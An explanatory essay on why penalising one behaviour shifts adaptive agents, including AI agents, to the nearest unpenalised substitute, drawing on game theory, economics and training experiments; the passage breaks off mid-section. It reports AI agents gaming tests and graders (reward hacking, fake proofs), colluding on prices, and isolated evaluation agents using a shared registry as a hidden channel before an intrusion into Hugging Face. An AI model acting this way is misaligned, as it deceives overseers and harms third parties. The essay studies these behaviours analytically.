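# Why penalising one bad behaviour moves adaptive agents to the nearest unpenalised one, and what changing their incentives does instead

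## What a nearest unblocked strategy is, and what counts as an adaptive population

A nearest unblocked strategy is the behaviour most similar to a penalised one that still serves the same goal without triggering the penalty. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a simulated market in which three to eight AI agents paid the same wholesale price and each sought its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on price floors by the third round. Agents with no direct channel still colluded, by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. The researchers had removed a channel rather than penalised its use, but the pattern is the same because high prices were still profitable and the agents still had a way to coordinate them.

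The term comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. People and firms show the same pattern when a regulator outlaws one profitable practice and they switch to a similar one.

### From X to X′

The usual statement of the idea is *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page that the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital, a former explanatory website. Suppose an agent ranks its options by some criterion and X comes first. The designer dislikes X and adds a penalty term P, meant to cover everything of X's kind. The agent then takes the best remaining option, which may well be X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger P. The agent is applying the same ranking as before with some options moved down, so it needs no malice or hidden preference for X to choose X′.

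Yudkowsky illustrates this with a thought experiment. Programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness, and at first it tells jokes and helps carry out the rubbish. With more computing power, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points from its score for any event classed as the AI administering heroin, and it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it looks into inventing a new one. They penalise all drugs that the AI administers, and it plans to have a separate machine administer them, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. They penalise persuasion, and it goes back to helping with the rubbish. This seems to work until the AI becomes capable enough to consider altering brains to produce their own opiates.

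In symbols, the AI's preferences in round i are a scoring rule Uᵢ, whose best attainable option Xᵢ the programmers find unacceptable. They add a penalty Pᵢ to get a new rule, Uᵢ₊₁, whose best option looks fine. Then the set of options grows, and the new best option, Xᵢ₊₁, differs from Xᵢ by little more than it takes to escape Pᵢ. A designer who judges the penalty just after adding it, before the options grow, will think it worked.

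A milder version happened in a naval wargame tournament, for which Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets. The rules made each side hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them for damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 so that ships could no longer trade places instantly. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole let a fleet keep its agility by having damaged ships sink themselves.

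### When to expect it

One of the three preconditions Yudkowsky gives on Arbital for a nearest unblocked strategy is that the agent is searching for whatever meets its criterion, so that a search blocked at X can land on an X′ that also meets it. An agent with no goal beyond avoiding the penalty has no reason to look for a substitute. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on training agents with automatically checked penalties, supports this. Agents trained on a penalty alone, with no reward for finishing the task, settled into harmless inactivity, and their task success fell to zero in every repetition.

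The domain must also have too many options for anyone to list the neighbours of X. For example, nobody can check every chemical that works almost like heroin. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), by contrast, a designer who penalises playing in the centre can check the other eight squares and be sure that none of them works almost like the centre.

Finally, the designer must lack a complete definition of what is valuable. Chess is too complicated for anyone to list the good moves, but chess programs don't need endless patching because the rules define exactly which final positions count as a win. Most human concerns have no such definition. The set of poisonous molecules, for example, has an extremely complicated boundary, which a handful of labelled examples is unlikely to capture.

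The same argument applies to a cleaning robot that rushes its work and breaks a white vase. Its owner adds a rule against breaking white vases, and the robot breaks a blue one. When the owner adds a rule about blue vases, it breaks a red one. The robot rushes because rushing scores well, and whatever makes it score well is probably true of many similar behaviours, so there are likely to be other high-scoring options close to the forbidden one. Alignment researchers have proposed getting the robot to infer "break no vases" from the first few rules, or giving it a list of permitted actions instead.

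The argument conflates the next-best behaviour with the most similar one. The next best depends on the agent's ranking, while similarity is a judgement about what the behaviours have in common. The two coincide when behaviours similar to X share the features that made X rewarding and P misses some of those behaviours. They can also differ. For example, a robot penalised for one kind of breakage might find that working slowly is now its best option. Arbital's wording is that the next-best thing "may be" a very similar one, and we can find out how often it is only by looking at cases.

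Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the page that hardly anyone would build such a system, because a design that maximises an explicit goal and rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties looked "totally doomed" to him. Yudkowsky answered that their real disagreement was probably about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich space of options. He expected them to, even in the designs Christiano favoured. The objection has some force for engineers, who can choose an agent's goal, but much less for regulators, who can do little to change firms' desire for profit.

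Yudkowsky extends the idea to people, though he warns that humans obeying the law are a poor analogy for algorithms. Some economic actors expect no legal or social penalty for following the letter of a rule and ignoring its spirit. He writes that when a lucrative strategy becomes illegal, these actors very often move to a nearby strategy that barely stays within the wording. He gives no examples, so this is still a prediction about markets.

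### Games, payoffs and equilibria

When several agents respond to one another, rather than one agent responding to a designer, the best substitute for each depends on what the others do. Game theory describes such situations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as two or more players, with a set of strategies and a payoff function for each. Its opening example is the stag hunt. Two hunters lose sight of each other, and each must decide whether to keep pursuing a stag, which takes two people to catch, or settle for a hare, which takes one.

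| | Second hunter: stag | Second hunter: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter: stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **First hunter: hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are payoffs, which measure how much each player values the outcome. The first hunter's payoff is written first. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 0. A strategy is a plan that covers every choice the player may have to make. Each hunter makes only one choice here, but a shopkeeper who sets prices every day might have the strategy "charge whatever my rival charged yesterday".

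A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. If both hunters go for the stag, that is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to hare drops from 2 to 1. If both go for hares, that is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to stag drops from 1 to 0. The payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium will occur, even though both hunters prefer the first.

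An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, even though both would get more if both cooperated. Urging them to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs, so it doesn't change the equilibrium.

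### Three ways a population adapts

An adaptive population here means a group of agents whose behaviour changes with payoffs, whether through individual learning, imitation or selection.

In individual learning, an agent adjusts to the results of its own actions. For example, a shopkeeper raises a price, loses customers and lowers it again. Most AI systems do something similar in training, when an algorithm called gradient descent changes the system's internal numbers step by step to reduce its measured error.

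A second shopkeeper who sees the first one's queue can copy the price without any trial and error. Language-model agents can imitate each other without any training, as Vaid (2026) showed in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments on 20,111 agents. The agents wrote code for problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but 7% of the agents working alone did so anyway. Other agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so something in the record changed the agents' behaviour.

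It is less clear how much this copying depended on whether cheating succeeded. When Vaid added a note to the record that auditors had since overturned the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%, so the prospect of success had some effect. But in another experiment a reviewing AI rejected nearly every cheat, and 59 of 172 agents who saw those cheats still cheated. Vaid suggests that the record showed agents how to cheat as well as that cheating was allowed, since it included code that passed a test no honest solution could pass. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems of one type, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often such copying starts in ordinary use.

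Selection changes a population even when none of its members change, as when shops with bad prices close and shops with good ones open branches. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares training an AI model to the development of a single organism. It compares the forces of evolution to the choices developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, ban or copy.

The standard model of selection is the replicator dynamics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) works through for the prisoner's dilemma. Each generation, a strategy's share of the population is multiplied by its average payoff divided by the population's average payoff. With the payoffs above, random pairing and half the population cooperating at the start, cooperators average 1, defectors average 2 and the population averages 1.5. The cooperators' share therefore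 falls from a half to a third in one generation, then to a sixth and then to one in twenty-one, without any individual reconsidering its strategy.

Imitation can also follow the replicator equation. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives an elementary proof that random imitation follows this equation once chance fluctuations average out, for players who compare their latest payoffs and then keep or change their strategies. Someone who sees only the shares of each behaviour in a market may therefore be unable to tell whether firms are copying one another or failing and being replaced. The difference matters to a rule-maker because warning existing firms may slow the copying but does not affect which firms survive.

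### Prohibitions, penalties and changed incentives

A prohibition is a rule that forbids a named behaviour, whether or not breaking it carries a penalty. The instruction against cheating in Vaid's experiments was a prohibition. A penalty is an amount subtracted from an agent's payoff when someone or something detects a stated condition, called the trigger. The trigger is distinct from the harm the penalty is meant to prevent. For example, a speed camera responds to a car's speed at one spot on the road, but it exists to prevent crashes. A change of underlying incentives alters the rules or payoffs so that agents no longer gain from any behaviour in the harmful class, without anyone having to list those behaviours.

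Suppose a factory saves 10 by dumping solvent A in a river, 9 by dumping the equally harmful solvent B, and nothing by treating its waste.

| | No rule | Prohibition of A, at no cost | Penalty of 15 for dumping A | Charge of 12 for the harm from either solvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dump A** | 10 | 10 | −5 | −2 |
| **Dump B** | 9 | 9 | 9 | −3 |
| **Treat the waste** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A factory that cares only about money ignores a prohibition that carries no penalty. Under the penalty it switches to solvent B, and the river is no cleaner. Only the charge makes treating the waste its best option, and the charge would do the same for a solvent C that nobody has yet thought of. This assumes that someone can measure the harm. The gauge reading used to set the charge is also a trigger, so a factory that can discharge its waste downstream of the gauge can avoid the charge without treating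 the waste.

Penalties also differ from physical barriers in that an agent can choose to break a rule and accept the penalty. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) builds this choice into a planning program. In emergency mode, the program looks for the fastest plan and uses penalties only to choose between equally fast ones. In ordinary mode, it minimises penalties first and uses speed to break ties. The same penalty can therefore determine which plan the program chooses in one mode and hardly affect the choice in the other.

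The figures in the factory example were chosen so that the factory would switch to B. We have no such table for real agents, so we need to find out three things: when a penalty leads to substitution rather than compliance or inactivity, how close the substitute is to the original in form and in harm, and what ends the cycle of patching and substitution.

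## Why a penalised agent moves to a close substitute

In a simple version of the cleaning robot example, the robot chooses only its speed, x. Its payoff is 30 − (x − 6)², because going faster gets more cleaning done, but above 6 the robot starts to miss dirt. It picks 6, for a payoff of 30. At any speed above 2 it also breaks things, but the breakages don't affect its payoff. After seeing it break vases at 6, the owner subtracts a heavy penalty from its payoff at any speed from 5 to 7. The robot slows to just under 5, where its payoff is still about 29. At 2, the fastest harmless speed, its payoff would be only 14.

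| Rule | Robot's best speed | Robot's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6 | 30 |
| Heavy penalty from 5 to 7 | just under 5 or just over 7 | about 29 |
| Heavy penalty from 4 to 8 | just under 4 or just over 8 | about 26 |
| Heavy penalty from 3 to 9 | just under 3 or just over 9 | about 21 |
| Charge of 8 per unit of speed above 2 | 2 | 14 |

### The edge of the penalised range

The robot stops at the edge because its payoff is smooth and has a single peak. At any speed outside the penalised range, a small step towards 6 raises the payoff, until the next step would trigger the penalty. Avoiding the penalty also lowers the payoff very little, because a smooth curve is nearly flat around its peak. Moving a distance d away from 6 lowers the payoff by d², so a move of 1 reduces it by 1, and a move of 0.5 reduces it by only 0.25.

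Making the penalty larger doesn't help. Any penalty above 1 moves the robot out of the range from 5 to 7, and a penalty of 1,000 would have the same effect. The two edges of the range are equally good for the robot, so it may choose the upper one, in which case it goes faster than before and probably breaks more.

At a speed of 2, going slightly faster earns the robot 8 per unit of extra speed, and the charge cancels that gain. Above 2, the payoff after the charge is 14 − (x − 2)², which peaks at 2, so this one rule keeps the robot at 2 without a series of wider and wider penalties. At a lower rate of 6 per unit, the robot would settle at a speed of 3.

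In economics, a notch is a threshold where the payoff jumps, like the edge of the owner's penalty, and a kink is a threshold where only the payoff's slope changes, like the point where the charge begins. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews research, mostly on tax systems, that studies how people and firms respond to incentives by measuring how they cluster at these thresholds. The clusters are often blurred, since few people can choose their income exactly. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022) models taxpayers who can choose from only a limited set of incomes. Those who want to earn exactly the amount at a kink take the closest income available to them, which spreads the cluster roughly evenly on both sides of the kink.

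AI agents behave similarly when they learn under a limit. *HASARD* (2025) provides simulated tasks in which agents must balance reward against safety costs. It includes a training method that keeps adjusting the penalty to hold costs near a set limit. Agents trained this way stayed close to the limit wherever it was set, and earned less reward when it was tighter. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method itself pushes costs towards the limit.

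### Why learning favours nearby behaviour

So far the robot has known its payoff at every speed. A robot that has to learn by trial and error is even more likely to end up close to where it started. Suppose it makes small random changes to its speed and keeps those that raise its payoff, much as evolution does with mutations. Changes of up to 1.5 can take it from 6 to 4.9, where it avoids the penalty. Slowing down further from there lowers its payoff, so it never settles at 2. If a different brush raised the payoff at a speed of 20 to 29.5, the robot would not discover this either, because it would have to pass through speeds with low payoffs to get there.

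Local search can also fail to leave the penalised range. With a flat penalty of 15 on speeds between 5 and 7, the robot earns 15 at a speed of 6 and 14.75 at 5.5. If it can only try changes of up to half a unit, it stays at 6 and incurs the penalty. A learner can adopt a substitute only if it has some chance of trying it.

Language models usually have that chance, because they choose at random among many possible outputs. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several attempts, and the training algorithm makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, this training ends at the fully rewarded policy closest to the starting one. A policy is the set of probabilities a model gives to its possible outputs. The paper measures closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities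 differs from another.

For example, suppose a model cheats by method A in 90% of its attempts, cheats by method B in 8% and works honestly in 2%. The designer then stops rewarding A but still gives full reward for B and honest work. The closest policy that always earns the reward drops A and keeps B and honest work in the same ratio as before, so the model now cheats by method B in 80% of its attempts. B is more common than honest work only because the model already used it more often, since both earn the same reward.

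The proof assumes that each output earns either full reward or nothing, and that the possible policies form a mathematically convenient set. The second assumption may not hold for a real neural network. However, the experiments are consistent with the proof's conclusion. Shenfeld and colleagues trained language models on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. At the same accuracy, reinforcement learning changed the models' outputs less than training on worked examples did. A comparison of four training methods on the science questions suggested that this was because reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts. The methods that did so kept the model close to its old behaviour, whether or not they also pushed it away from wrong answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the smaller change to training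 on the model's own outputs. Neither paper penalised a behaviour to see what replaced it.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on puzzles that require an arithmetic expression using each of several given numbers once to reach a target. The model writes its answer as code and also supplies the test that checks the answer, so it can cheat in several ways. Before reinforcement learning, it replaced the test with one that always passes in 2.0% of attempts, deleted the check on which numbers it had used in 1.6%, and substituted an easier puzzle in 0.8%.

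With no penalty, the model learned to replace the test in most attempts. When the researchers penalised only that cheat, the model stopped using it completely but came to delete the check in about 26% of attempts. Penalties of different sizes gave similar results, as the robot example would suggest. Of the two unpenalised cheats, the model switched to the one that had been more common at the start. One would expect this if learning builds on what a model already does, but with only two candidates it could easily be chance.

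Ward and colleagues saw a much smaller model shift to an even closer substitute. They rewarded it for answering simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and gave it a bonus for using "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". Without a penalty, it often used both "actually" and "indeed". When they penalised every bonus word except "indeed", it used "indeed" consistently. They deliberately chose tasks and detectors for which a penalty has this effect, so the experiments show that the mechanism exists but not how common it is.

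What an agent has already learned also affects which substitutes it can find. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the puzzle that Ward and colleagues later used. Khalifa and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated. After reinforcement learning, it cheated in up to 96% of attempts, almost always by overriding the test. A 3-billion-parameter model that had seen no such examples left the test alone and changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the examples taught a particular way of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat. The models also differed in size, so the examples may not fully explain the difference.

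Switching costs make nearby behaviour more attractive even when an agent knows all its options. Suppose the robot knows that a speed of 20 is worth 29.5, but each unit of change in speed subtracts 0.1. Moving to 20 would leave it with 28.1, while moving to just under 5 would leave it with about 28.9, so it chooses the speed just under 5.

Nvidia did much the same after October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. One of the criteria was how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia's A100 was exactly at the threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, Nvidia's A800 for the Chinese market ran at 400, and its other main specifications were the same or almost the same. Adjusting one feature of an existing chip was presumably much cheaper than designing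 a new one. The A800 was well below the threshold, and HotHardware wondered whether Nvidia was leaving room to sell a 500-gigabyte version later.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that US officials thought the substitute chips could offer capability "nearly comparable" to the originals for training AI models. In October 2023 the officials dropped the data-exchange criterion and adopted criteria based on total performance, performance density and whether a chip was designed or marketed for data centres. The new criteria covered many more chips, including some made for gaming.

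### What "nearest" means when there is no scale

Many choices can't be placed on a scale the way speeds can. We can't measure the distance between two ways of cheating on a test, for example, so calling one the nearest substitute for the other can seem subjective. Economists who study what people buy avoid this problem by inferring how close two products are from how many buyers switch between them.

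Suppose an agent can choose A, a close variant B, or an honest option C, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 2. A designer then penalises A by 5. In the simplest model, called logit, the agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to e to the power of its payoff. The randomness represents everything that affects the choice but isn't included in the listed payoffs. Since B and C have the same payoff, the penalty raises their probabilities equally, however similar A and B are.

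That is often unrealistic. In the standard example, commuters choose between a car and two buses that differ only in colour. If all three are equally attractive, plain logit gives each a third of the commuters, so painting some of the buses a new colour would cut the share who drive from a half to a third. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* avoids this result by grouping the buses in a "nest". In the extreme case where the buses are perfect substitutes, half the commuters drive and a quarter take each bus. Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021) describe the choice as two steps, first choosing a nest and then an option within it.

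In this example, A and B share a nest and C is on its own. The nest parameter, λ, ranges from 0 to 1. *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis*, a guide to estimating such models, explains that 1 − λ measures how strongly the unlisted influences on the options in a nest are correlated. When λ is 1, the model reduces to plain logit. Here λ is 0.5.

In the first step, the nest's weight is (e^(3/λ) + e^(2/λ))^λ, or about 21.4, and C's weight is e², or about 7.4, so the agent chooses the nest 74% of the time. Within the nest it chooses A 88% of the time, so it chooses A 65% of the time overall. After the penalty, the nest's weight falls to about 7.4, almost all of it due to B.

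| | Plain logit, before | Plain logit, after | Nested logit, before | Nested logit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A (penalised)** | 58% | 1% | 65% | 0% |
| **B (close variant)** | 21% | 50% | 9% | 50% |
| **C (honest)** | 21% | 50% | 26% | 50% |

Under nested logit, A loses about 65 percentage points and B gains about 41 of them, or 63% of the loss. B and C end up level in both models, because they have the same payoff and almost no one still chooses A. The models differ in where A's users went, which the shares after the penalty don't show on their own.

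That 63% is a diversion ratio. *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) defines this as the fraction of consumers leaving a product after a price rise who switch to a particular substitute. Competition authorities use diversion ratios to judge mergers, since two firms have more to gain from merging and raising prices if their customers readily switch between them. A penalty on a behaviour acts like a price rise, so the same measure can describe how much of the behaviour is replaced by a harmful variant, by honest conduct or by giving up the activity.

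Under plain logit, the diversion ratio to B is B's share divided by the combined share of everything except A. A regulator who applied this rule to the nested shares of 65%, 9% and 26% would expect only about 26% of A's users to move to B. That estimate is too low, because B was rare only while A was available. Most agents with a reason to choose B had an even better reason to choose A.

The share of those leaving A who move to B also depends on the size of the penalty. In the nested example, it is about 45% for a very small penalty and 63% for the penalty of 5. Conlon and Mortimer show that this share, the diversion ratio, is generally not constant in nested logit. They also use car sales data to compare how buyers respond to small price rises with what they would choose if their preferred car were unavailable. The estimated switch to buying none of the cars was about 30% lower when based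 on the data on unavailable cars. A regulator who measures substitution under a mild fine may therefore be wrong about what a ban would do.

Researchers have to estimate the nest parameter, λ, from actual choices, because behaviours that look alike to the designer may be poor substitutes. *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* estimates it from data on where Japanese firms built new plants in Europe, treating each country's regions as a nest. The estimated λ was 0.25 for Italy and 0.86 for the United Kingdom, so Italian regions were much closer substitutes for one another than British ones.

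### When the agent does something else

An agent that searches widely and can switch easily has no particular reason to stay close to the penalised behaviour. A robot that could try every speed freely would find the brush that makes a speed of 20 worth 29.5 and switch straight to that speed. The harm would then depend on what happens at 20, and a designer who had checked only the speeds around the penalty would have no warning of it.

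The prediction also fails when the agent has no attractive substitute, for instance because the penalty covers all of them. Khalifa and colleagues penalised every attempt in which their model passed the test without solving the puzzle. All such attempts involved tampering with one of the two files the model had received, so the penalty covered every way to cheat. Cheating fell below 20% and the model's honest performance kept improving. Ward and colleagues used the same kind of puzzle but penalised only one of the cheats, and their model switched to another. The two experiments used different models and settings, but the contrast suggests that the penalty's coverage mattered more than its size.

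The complete penalty also reduced cheating it did not cover, which is the opposite of substitution. Khalifa and colleagues tested the trained models on ordinary programming problems, where the usual cheat was to write the expected answers into the code. Among solutions that passed the visible tests on one set of problems, 38% were cheats when the model had trained without a penalty and 15% when it had trained with the largest penalty. The 15% rate was still well above the original model's 3%, measured before it had learned to cheat.

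Sometimes the honest option is the next best. If B's payoff is 1 instead of 2 in the nested logit example, only about 36% of A's lost share goes to B and the other 64% goes to C, the honest option, even though A and B are as similar as before. In practice, an agent may choose honesty without a penalty. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning without first showing them examples of cheating. Six never started cheating, although nothing penalised it, and they got better at solving the puzzle.

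## What changes when many agents adapt to one another

The robot and the factory each had a best substitute that didn't depend on anyone else. When sellers look for a new way to collude, each seller's best choice depends on the others, because matching a rival's high price is profitable only if the rival keeps its price high too. A penalty can therefore leave several stable outcomes, good and bad, and which one the agents settle into depends on what they were doing when the penalty took effect.

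### Two sellers and three strategies

Suppose two sellers each choose between competing (C), agreeing on a high price by private message (M), and keeping prices high by matching the rival's posted price (P). The first three rows of the table show a seller's payoff against each of its rival's choices. The last two rows show the effects of two rule changes.

| Own strategy | Rival plays C | Rival plays M | Rival plays P |
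|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **M** | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **P** | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **M, with a penalty of 5** | −5 | −1 | −3 |
| **C, with a higher reward for undercutting** | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

With no penalty, each seller's best reply is to copy the other's strategy, so there are three equilibria in which both sellers do the same thing. Both prefer the one where they message each other and earn 4 each.

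A penalty of 5 on M makes messaging worse than competing whatever the rival does, so the messaging equilibrium disappears. The matching and competing equilibria remain. If sellers move together from messaging to matching, their payoffs drop from 4 to 3, compared with a drop to 1 if they move together to competing. The regulator has stopped the messages, but prices may hardly change.

Suppose sellers meet rivals at random, and a share p of them match prices while the rest compete. Matching earns 3p on average and competing earns 1 + p, so matching is better when p is more than a half. Below that, a seller who posts a high price usually meets a rival who competes, and earns nothing.

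A regulator could instead raise the reward for undercutting a colluder from 2 to 4.5, perhaps by making it easier for buyers to switch to the cheaper seller. Competing is then the best choice against every strategy, so the only equilibrium is for both sellers to compete. The change would also prevent a fourth way of colluding that nobody has thought of, as long as that collusion earned each seller less than 4.5. A reward of 3.5 would remove matching but not messaging, so a regulator who could go no higher would still need the penalty on M.

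This holds when the sellers meet once. If they meet repeatedly, each can threaten to stop cooperating after being undercut. Suppose another round follows each one with probability δ, and both sellers match prices until one undercuts the other, then compete in every later round. Matching earns 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Undercutting earns 4.5 once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 4.5 + δ/(1 − δ). Matching earns more when δ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. The same threat can sustain messaging when δ is above 1/7, if messaging carries no penalty.

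When δ is 0.9, this threat fails only if the reward for undercutting exceeds 21. If the regulator paid that much, two sellers could take turns posting a high price for the other to undercut, and each would average more than 10 a round. The threat works only between sellers who remember earlier rounds, and experiments can test whether pricing agents learn to use it.

### How a substitute spreads

The replicator dynamics, applied earlier to the prisoner's dilemma one generation at a time, also has a continuous form:

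ẋᵢ = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, ẋᵢ is how fast that share is changing, fᵢ is the strategy's average payoff and f̄ is the population's average payoff. A strategy grows when it earns more than average, and it grows faster when more agents already use it, because others have more agents to copy. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, so an agent has to discover a substitute before it can spread.

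Once the penalty has eliminated messaging, the share p of sellers who match prices changes at the rate ṗ = p(1 − p)(2p − 1). The share falls to zero if it starts below a half and rises to one if it starts above. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) found the same pattern in a game of this type between two agents who learn from their own payoffs. When the agents rarely experimented, both pure equilibria were stable and the mixed equilibrium between them was unstable.

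Just after the penalty starts, most sellers may still be messaging. Competing and matching both earn 2 against them, so messaging sellers don't affect which of the two does better. The difference between the payoffs of matching and competing equals the difference between their shares of sellers, so the more common one earns more. If 6% of sellers are matching and 4% are competing when the penalty starts, matching eventually takes over. If those figures are reversed, competing does. In this model, a regulator would do better to make competing more common than matching before penalising messages.

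A substitute that works for one agent alone, such as the factory's solvent B, doesn't need this head start. Suppose each of 1,000 factories has a 0.1% chance of discovering such a solvent in a year. Any one of them will probably never find it, but there is a 63% chance that at least one will within the year, and the others can then copy it. Imitation therefore makes it less of a limit on substitution that a single learner may never try a distant option. Copying is also fast in large populations. If the solvent's payoff is always 1 higher than the alternative's, then under the replicator equation its use spreads from one factory in 1,000 to half of them in 6.9 units of time, and from one in 10,000 to half in only 9.2.

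Some harmful behaviours become less profitable as they spread. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through the standard example, in which animals contest a resource worth 2. Aggressive "hawks" take it from peaceful "doves", but two hawks who meet fight, with injury counted as a loss of 4. Hawks and doves earn the same when half the population are hawks. If someone removed half of the hawks, the remaining ones would earn more than doves, and their share would climb back to a half. Doubling the loss from injury would lower the stable share to a quarter. Garrido-Merchán points out that the level of aggression that persists changes only when the ratio of the resource's value to the injury loss changes.

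Irregular enforcement can also leave a population with a high rate of violations, even when the punishment is elimination. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model copies of an AI agent that must each choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations, only the copies that chose the task reproduce, and in the other 20%, only those that followed the rule do. A lineage whose copies all make the same choice dies out the first time only the other choice allows reproduction. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies choose the task. This result depends on every copy facing the same conditions in each generation and on copies that make the wrong choice leaving no descendants.

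### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Vaid's experiments showed that coding agents readily copy an accepted cheat. They also tested how cheating starts, how far it spreads and what stops it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the fault. In most experiments, software labelled a submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests.

Vaid first put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record that started empty. In the first round, with nothing to copy, 133 of 408 agents cheated, although cheating was prohibited. Much of this seems to have come from telling agents, in one sentence of their instructions, that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents who were told this while working alone, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who worked in teams with an empty record and were not told it.

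To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem over five rounds and saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents said nothing, the share of the other agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent cheated to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Unlike price matching, cheating could spread before half the population was doing it, because cheating code passes the test whether or not other agents cheat.

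The spread did not continue when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents solved two problems within one conversation, and 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The habit seems to have depended on access to the earlier conversation.

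Knowing that another agent had been punished was a weak deterrent. Agents also learned from the note about the auditors that the cheating teammate had been penalised, yet most of them still imitated the cheat. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code instead of pasting a teammate's, so a detector that recognised only the text of known cheats would have missed them.

Warnings from honest agents worked better, but mainly before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record was unlabelled, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted. In another experiment with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two.

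Cheating has also spread among agents when nobody planted it. The technology site tbreak reports that in a Google DeepMind experiment, 100 AI agents had honestly solved 37 mathematical problems when one found a way to fool the automatic grader. The method spread through a shared library, and the agents cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes, partly with fake proofs. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing fakes, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to block the exploit.

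A more serious case occurred at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Brennan and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, each meant to be isolated, used a shared software registry as a message board. About 700 then took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says that unwanted behaviour seems to have spread between the agents, but that it is unclear how strong this effect was. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that read the messages may have been unusually ready to act on them.

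### When heavier penalties lead to a worse outcome

Penalties can also discourage agents from good behaviour when it requires coordination. For example, two hospitals that keep paper records might both benefit from moving to the same electronic format, A or B. If they choose different formats, they incur a penalty k, which is zero or negative. The two hospitals always receive the same payoff.

| | Second hospital: format A | Second hospital: paper | Second hospital: format B |
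|---|---|---|---|
| **First hospital: format A** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **First hospital: paper** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **First hospital: format B** | k | 0 | 10 |

These are the payoffs of the penalty game that Claus and Boutilier (1998) gave to pairs of learning agents in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. The agents used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate of each action's payoff and moves it a little towards each new payoff from that action. An independent learner does this while ignoring its partner.

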